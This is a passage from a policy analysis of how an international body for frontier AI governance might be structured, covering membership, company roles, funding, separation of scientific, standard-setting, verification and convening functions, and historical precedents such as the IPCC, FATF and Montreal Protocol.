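Of the 37 members that SESEC lists, 16 are in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. President Xi presented the organisation as an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). Guterres told the same conference that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Members do not necessarily share all of China's views. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa also backed the leaders' Call for control of frontier models, which suggests that they want both technology and safeguards and will look for each wherever it is offered.

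To bring in such countries, a body with real decisions to make has to offer more than the right to comment on drafts, which is about all that Basel's outsiders get. But consensus would be very hard if each of 190 countries had a vote. The World Bank's members deal with a similar problem by sharing seats, so that 25 directors represent 189 countries. An AI body that did the same would have a 60% chance of reaching consensus under the simplified calculation. Some of the difficulty would remain, because countries that share a seat have to agree among themselves first. Adan and colleagues mention that neighbouring countries could also share a regional AI safety institute. This would make a shared seat much more valuable, because the representative would have engineers to consult.

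### What role companies should have

Companies could take part as voters, observers, witnesses or funders. In any of these roles, they could capture the body, meaning bend it to their own interests.

SCSP's *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)* would give companies votes. SCSP is an American think tank founded by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt. Its forum would grow out of the G20, admit other states that host a large developer, and treat companies above a certain level of computing power as full members. States together would have twice as many votes as companies. Each state would have at least one vote, and its share would depend on how many member companies it hosts.

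For example, if 20 states and 30 companies joined and each company had one vote, the states would share 60. Suppose 20 of the companies were American and ten were Chinese. The 18 states without a large developer would get one vote each, the United States 28 and China 14. The American government and American companies would then have 48 of the 90 votes, a majority, while the 18 states would have a fifth. If decisions required a two-thirds majority, the companies could block any decision with one state's support.

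American companies would not always vote with Washington, which forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, and as competitors they often disagree with one another. But they would probably agree on matters such as the cost of testing, where a voting bloc would do the most damage.

Bayer's *Proposal for an International AI Governance Organisation to Prevent Catastrophic AI Outcomes* would give states, companies, researchers and civil society equal representation. States could veto the basic standards but not their technical enforcement, and companies could not define the risk categories alone. Rotating seats, open nominations, a right of appeal and published records of who influenced a decision would guard against capture. These safeguards would be useful in any design. Equal representation is less convincing, because many AI researchers depend on companies for money or access to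 models, so industry could have more than a quarter of the influence. Governments would also have to accept rules written by a group in which the people who apply them at home were a minority.

Companies that attend as observers have no vote, but one with fifty specialists can still shape a first draft before a small delegation has read it. Adan and colleagues would admit companies only to working groups that need their expertise, keep them out of any group that sets priorities, and require them to have kept their existing safety commitments. They also advise against giving the whole network access to unreleased models. Companies might trust the British or American institute with such a model, but probably not ten institutes with different levels of security.

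Companies fit best as witnesses, who answer questions on the record and leave before the members decide. Companies could still capture the body by choosing what to reveal, so members would also need to hear from independent evaluators. A body that sets standards should make companies witnesses by default and observers on particular technical projects, without votes in either role.

### Who pays

Voluntary contributions are the quickest way to fund a new body, but they are also the easiest funding to lose, because a donor can stop paying without resigning or giving a reason. If one donor provides 30% of the budget, as the United States long did for the IPCC, and then stops, the others have to pay 43% more to fill the gap.

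A host institution can protect a body from this, but only if the host has its own income. The Bank for International Settlements does, but no AI organisation has comparable funds. Adan and colleagues considered housing the network's secretariat in the British or American institute, the OECD or the UN, all of which depend on public money. A national host also gains influence over hiring and access, so Chinese officials would have doubts about a secretariat in London, as American officials would about one in Shanghai.

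Fixed shares are steadier. Adan and colleagues suggest a formula based on factors such as members' GDP. WAICO will group its members into contribution classes, a system borrowed from the Universal Postal Union. According to Magliveras, a member that wants to leave must give a year's notice and still owes any unpaid contributions. WAICO can also take money from companies and individuals if its council approves and the money does not distort its purposes. This leaves much to the council's judgement, because donors rarely disclose an intention to influence an organisation in that way.

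Members may fail to pay even when they are obliged to. In 2011, the United States stopped paying its 22% share of UNESCO's budget after the organisation admitted Palestine. It lost its vote two years later and did not resume payments for a decade.

SCSP would tie money to votes more closely. States would pay most of the budget in proportion to their votes, and companies would pay the rest according to their market value. This gives a large payer a reason to stay, but the body would lose more of its funding if that payer left. In the invented case, the United States has 28 of the states' 60 votes. If states paid 70% of the budget, it would owe about a third of the total, a larger share than the one the IPCC has struggled to replace. American companies would pay a good part of the rest.

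A frontier AI body would be safer with fixed funding shares and a cap on each. If no member paid more than 15% of the budget, the others could replace the largest contribution by paying about 18% more, and a reserve equal to a year's spending would give them time to arrange it. Under the cap, the richest members would pay less than their size suggests, so middle-sized countries such as Canada and South Korea would have to pay more. If the body tested models itself, these contributions would probably not be enough. Governments could then charge developers a fee for each large training run and pass the money on without conditions, so that no company could withhold its payment after a bad result. The drawback is that the body would earn more when companies trained more large models, including ones it might want them to delay.

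## One body or several, and in what order

If one body tested AI models, took fees from the companies that train them and summoned governments after a bad result, it would be doing several jobs for people with opposed interests. Well before the leaders' Call in September 2026, people argued about whether one organisation should do all of this.

### Why the jobs interfere with each other

If a scientific finding can trigger a penalty, someone has a reason to change the finding. There is little direct evidence of how strongly this would affect an AI assessment, but the World Bank's experience is a warning. The Bank used to rank countries by how easy it was to do business in them, while also asking its member governments for capital. In 2021 outside investigators reported that staff, under pressure from senior managers, had altered China's data in the 2018 edition so that it ranked 78th instead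 of 85th. The Bank abandoned the ranking. Only prestige and some investment had depended on it, so the pressure would probably be worse if a finding could cut off a country's chip supply.

People also tell less to an organisation that can punish them. In 1975 the American aviation regulator began asking pilots to report their own mistakes and near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names before anyone else sees the reports.

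A body with penalties can still get reports if it punishes concealing an incident more than having one. Suppose a developer that reports an incident is fined 10, and outsiders would discover a concealed incident one time in five. The fine for concealment must then be above 50 to make reporting the less expensive choice. If the body cuts the fine for those who report to 2, the concealment fine only needs to be above 10. Civil aviation uses a different compromise for governments. Its international organisation publishes the results of its safety audits but shares those of its security audits only among member states, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

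One organisation could manage these two conflicts if separate offices handled the reports and the penalties, but developers would have to believe that the offices did not share information. Membership is harder to divide. A scientific assessment benefits from every country's support, while rules take longer to agree or become weaker as more countries join. *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (Cihon, Maas and Kemp, 2020) compares two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to cut tariffs by 26%. In the round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to cut them by 38%. The later talks also covered services and patents, so the number of parties alone does not explain the delay. But negotiators of the 2015 Paris climate agreement did accept weaker legal obligations so that the United States, which later left, could join without a Senate vote.

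### What it costs to keep them apart

Separate organisations have to compete for the few people who can test a frontier model. They also create more meetings, and a small foreign ministry might cover one AI body properly but not four, while the companies it is trying to regulate can afford to attend every meeting.

Bodies with separate mandates can work against each other for years. Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, countries replaced the worst chemicals with hydrofluorocarbons. These spare the ozone layer but are potent greenhouse gases, so the protocol encouraged the use of gases that countries were trying to limit under a separate climate treaty. Governments did not agree to phase down hydrofluorocarbons until 2016.

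Governments and companies can also pick the forum that suits them. *Global AI governance* (Roberts, Hine and colleagues, 2024) points out that four international organisations were already writing AI standards, which lets companies choose among them. A strong central body makes such choices harder. Cihon and colleagues describe the World Trade Organization as so powerful that negotiators of environmental treaties avoided trade measures for fear of conflicting with its rules. Such power can also be a drawback, because some of those measures might have been useful.

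The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), written mainly by Chinese experts, attributes weak cooperation to fragmentation and calls for a framework centred on the UN. China has since founded its own AI organisation outside the UN, which suggests that even governments that favour a single centre may want to keep an alternative.

However, choosing another forum sometimes helps. When talks on landmines stalled in the 1990s, campaigners and sympathetic governments left the existing forum and negotiated a ban in Ottawa, but the largest military powers stayed out. The same defect would matter more in an AI agreement reached this way, because the absent countries would include those that build the models.

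Cihon and colleagues leave the choice open. They think a well-designed central body could be better than a patchwork, but that a bad one would be worse than none because it would block alternatives and discredit later attempts. They also observe that a decentralised system collapses only if all its parts fail at once. This holds when the parts can replace each other, as several testing institutes can, but not when each part depends on the one before. If an emergency response needs a standard-setter, a verifier and a convening body, and each independently does its job 80% of the time, the response will work only about half the time.

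### Networks, old and new

The Carnegie Endowment expects a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with no one in charge, because no single membership suits every task. Bodies open to all could handle science and broad principles, while smaller coalitions could set stricter standards. Carnegie concedes that rival coalitions could copy this approach. China's new organisation has made that a real concern.

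Roberts and colleagues would mostly improve existing institutions. They argue that new ones spread authority more thinly, and that the models people cite developed when international relations were friendlier. The G20 could, for example, give particular AI tasks to the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, as it has done with international tax. Now that the UN has set up its scientific panel, their doubts about creating new bodies look too strong for weak bodies but still reasonable for powerful ones. Existing institutions can be ineffective too. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, adopted its recommendation on AI ethics in 2021, but Roberts and colleagues report that fewer than a quarter had worked with the agency to put the proposed tools into practice.

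Komaitis (2026) proposes a looser arrangement in *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, a reply to the leaders' Call. Nobody runs the internet as a whole. One organisation writes technical standards, others hand out addresses, and security incident response teams grew up country by country after a 1988 worm disrupted much of the network. In 1990 those teams formed a forum to share what they learned. Komaitis wants AI testing institutes to develop in the same way, with common methods, controlled access to models, and accreditation for institutes that can handle the models securely. An institute in Nairobi might then notice a danger that one in California would miss.

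This is a good plan for testing, but it is less persuasive as a substitute for an institution that can make demands, because the internet's rules are largely self-enforcing. A network that ignores the common protocols cuts itself off. AI developers face no such automatic penalty for ignoring a safety test. Komaitis acknowledges that AI is far more concentrated than the internet was, and a handful of companies can refuse access to every institute in the network.

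### How older organisations gained functions

| Organisation | Founded | Early output | Added later |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | 1988 | First assessment, 1990 | Methods for counting national emissions, 1994 |
| Basel Committee | 1974 | Capital accord, 1988 | Graded reviews of members' rules, 2012 |
| FATF | 1989 | Recommendations, 1990 | Reviews of members from the early 1990s, list of uncooperative countries in 2000 |
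| International Maritime Organization | 1958 | Ship safety convention, 1960 | Compulsory audits of governments, 2016 |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | 1957 | Technical help and limited inspections | Much stronger inspection powers after the 1968 treaty |

Of the three cases, climate policy comes closest to a sequence in which facts come first, then rules, then enforcement. Governments signed the climate convention in 1992, two years after the IPCC's first report, but it set no binding cuts. The Kyoto Protocol did. It took three years to negotiate and another eight to enter into force, 15 years after the first report. The IPCC did not write or enforce those limits.

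The FATF hardly had a separate fact-finding stage. Within a year of being founded, it published a rough estimate of drug money together with the forty Recommendations. Its members soon began examining each other, but it did not publish a list of uncooperative countries and territories until June 2000. The list had 15 names, none of them members. By then rich governments had become much more hostile to offshore financial centres.

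The Basel Committee's 24-year wait to begin reviewing its members is even harder to explain as preparation. The FATF had shown in the 1990s that officials could review one another's countries, so supervisors could have learned how well before 2012. They started after a financial crisis had embarrassed them. The timing depended mostly on when governments were willing to act.

The Montreal Protocol did not follow this sequence. Governments signed it in September 1987, while scientists were still establishing what caused the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. The original text restricted trade with countries that did not join. The treaty's scientific panels came later, and governments tightened its limits on ozone-depleting chemicals from 1990 as the evidence improved. One treaty combined rules, scientific assessment and trade pressure, though different people did each job. Its task was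 easier than an AI treaty's would be, because few companies made the chemicals and those companies were developing substitutes.

The rest of the sequence is a matter of logic, because nobody can judge compliance with a rule that does not exist or apply a numerical limit to something nobody can measure. Governments could define a serious AI incident, require reports and penalise concealment within a year or so, because none of this depends on unsettled science. But a limit on dangerous AI abilities has to wait for a test that different institutes can repeat.

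Governments cannot leave as much time between steps as the earlier bodies did. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete keeps doubling every five months, it will grow about fivefold during the one year that Guterres has given governments to agree a framework. It would double 24 times in ten years, the gap between the FATF's Recommendations and its first list. Guterres would start with agreed safety measures and testing, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). President Macron would start with pressure. He told the Bridgetown summit that accepting the principles of the Paris Call should be a condition of market access, allAfrica reported. That would be quick, but a company can accept those principles without changing much, so governments would be excluding companies only for refusing to sign. Exclusion makes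 sense only once companies have at least one duty that an outsider can check.

### Designing the institution in the Call

The version of the Call published by the President of Finland gives the proposed institution three jobs: standards, verification and emergency meetings of states. The table shows the design that would best suit each job taken separately. The staff numbers are rough guesses.

| | Set standards | Enable verification | Convene states |
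|---|---|---|---|
| Members | About 30 regulators, including the American and Chinese ones, with some seats shared by regions | Countries that agree to let others review their supervision, including the main chip suppliers | Every UN member |
| Decision rule | Consensus on duties; updates to tests pass despite two objections | Reviewers' findings stand unless every member votes to overturn them | No vote; two matching test results trigger a meeting |
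| Staff | 30, mostly on loan from regulators | 150 permanent engineers and inspectors, with secure premises | Ten, with someone always on duty |
| Output | Incident forms, test methods, then pass marks | A public grade for each country and a confidential report | A meeting within a week and an agreed account of the facts |

The design for standards largely follows the Basel Committee's, and the United States might accept it.

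Verification needs a different decision rule, because under ordinary consensus a country could block its own bad grade. The rule in the table comes from the World Trade Organization, where since 1995 rulings have taken effect unless every member rejects them. It worked well until the United States blocked the appointment of new appeal judges, which it could do because appointments require ordinary consensus. Since the end of 2019, a losing country has been able to stop a ruling by appealing, because there are no judges to hear the appeal. An AI verifier's reviewers should therefore stay in office until members agree on replacements.

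The engineers would test regulators' skill and compare declared training runs with the hardware. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief on the technical options, describes computing power as one of the most promising things to verify, either by tracking AI chips or by changing their design. Redesigned chips could reduce the need for visits, but replacing the chips already in use would take years, and China would be unlikely to trust a monitoring device designed by an American company.

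A body that convenes states needs a rule for when to do so. Suppose developers train 40 harmless frontier models a year, and a test wrongly flags 5% of them. One institute acting alone would convene states about twice a year over harmless models. If two institutes had to agree and their errors were independent, a false alarm would come about once in ten years. But if each institute catches 90% of the dangerous models, requiring agreement would catch only 81%. Letting either institute raise the alarm would catch 99%, with about four false alarms a year. A sensible compromise is for one positive result to start private talks with the developer's government, and for two to bring in the other states.

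Put together, the three columns clash in several places:

- Kenya might have only a share of a seat where members set the threshold, but it would be summoned when a model crossed it. The more say such countries get over thresholds, the longer the thresholds will take to agree.
- The verifier holds details that a thief or an attacker would want. The meeting needs enough of them to persuade 190 governments, some of which would like to steal the model.
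- Regulators write the standards, and the verifier grades those same regulators. They may prefer standards on which they are sure to score well.
- If an alarm leads to restrictions, the developer's government has a reason to lean on its own institute. The second institute should be in another country, but the developer may not trust it with an unreleased model.

The Call's text also leaves out the job of reporting what the evidence shows, on which the other jobs depend. The UN's scientific panel could do it. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, Finlay (2026) and Costa Rica's technology minister complain that the scientists and the diplomats work on separate tracks, and want a formal channel between them before the next UN dialogue in May 2027. That channel should carry finished findings to the diplomats and questions back to the scientists. If it also carried draft findings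 to the people who decide on penalties, it would recreate the World Bank's problem.

### One body, three linked bodies or additions

A single organisation would need the fewest steps to get from a test result to a meeting, and small countries would need only one delegation. Hassabis's proposed American body, which would write standards, vet models and perhaps coordinate a slowdown, has the same attraction. But governments would have to accept all the jobs together. If one treaty covered both standards and foreign inspectors, Washington would probably stay out of both. Lobbyists could also concentrate on a single body, although Cihon and colleagues note that powerful companies can afford to lobby many forums too.

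With three linked bodies, a country could join one and refuse another. The links would have to be written down, since each body would otherwise wait for the others. For instance, the rules could give the standard-setter 30 days to respond when scientists report that a test no longer works, and let the verifier alert the convening staff without anyone's approval. This arrangement costs more and requires three founding negotiations. If one negotiation failed, the other two bodies would have to work without the third.

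Adding to existing bodies is the fastest option, and the Call itself asks governments to build on what they have. The evaluation network could extend its work on test methods, though China would have to join. Convening hardly needs a new institution. Under Article 99 of the UN Charter, the Secretary-General can bring any threat to international peace to the Security Council, and no permanent member can veto holding a meeting. Guterres invoked the article over Gaza on 6 December 2023, and two days later the Council voted on a resolution, which the United States vetoed. An AI emergency could also lead to a quick meeting and no action, but a new convening body would have no more power over Washington or Beijing.

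No existing organisation is suited to verification, because none has both the engineers to examine how governments supervise frontier developers and the members whose supervision matters most. It is probably best to add the other jobs to existing bodies now and found a separate verifier once there is a duty precise enough to check. Roberts and colleagues also allow for new institutions that fill gaps, as a secondary priority. A verifier should be a higher priority than that, because hiring engineers and building secure premises takes years, and governments could start on both before they agree what the engineers will inspect.

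### Signs that a body is drifting

Cihon and colleagues suggest watching whether AI bodies contradict each other, whether they coordinate, and whether anyone takes up neglected problems. They would survey officials and use software to compare the bodies' texts. That could reveal trouble between organisations. Trouble inside one would show up in other ways:

- Scientists start to discuss what a finding will trigger before they have agreed on the finding, or their stated confidence falls between drafts without new evidence.
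- A standard-setter publishes more and more principles and fewer tests that a regulator could run.
- Members raise a threshold shortly after a domestic company's model comes close to it.
- Countries' grades improve, but their evaluators do no better at finding a dangerous ability planted in a test model.
- Developers' incident reports drop after the first penalty, while reports from victims do not.
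- The convening staff go two years without calling a meeting or holding a drill. They may have had no reason to call one, but in a real emergency they would be using an untested list of telephone numbers.
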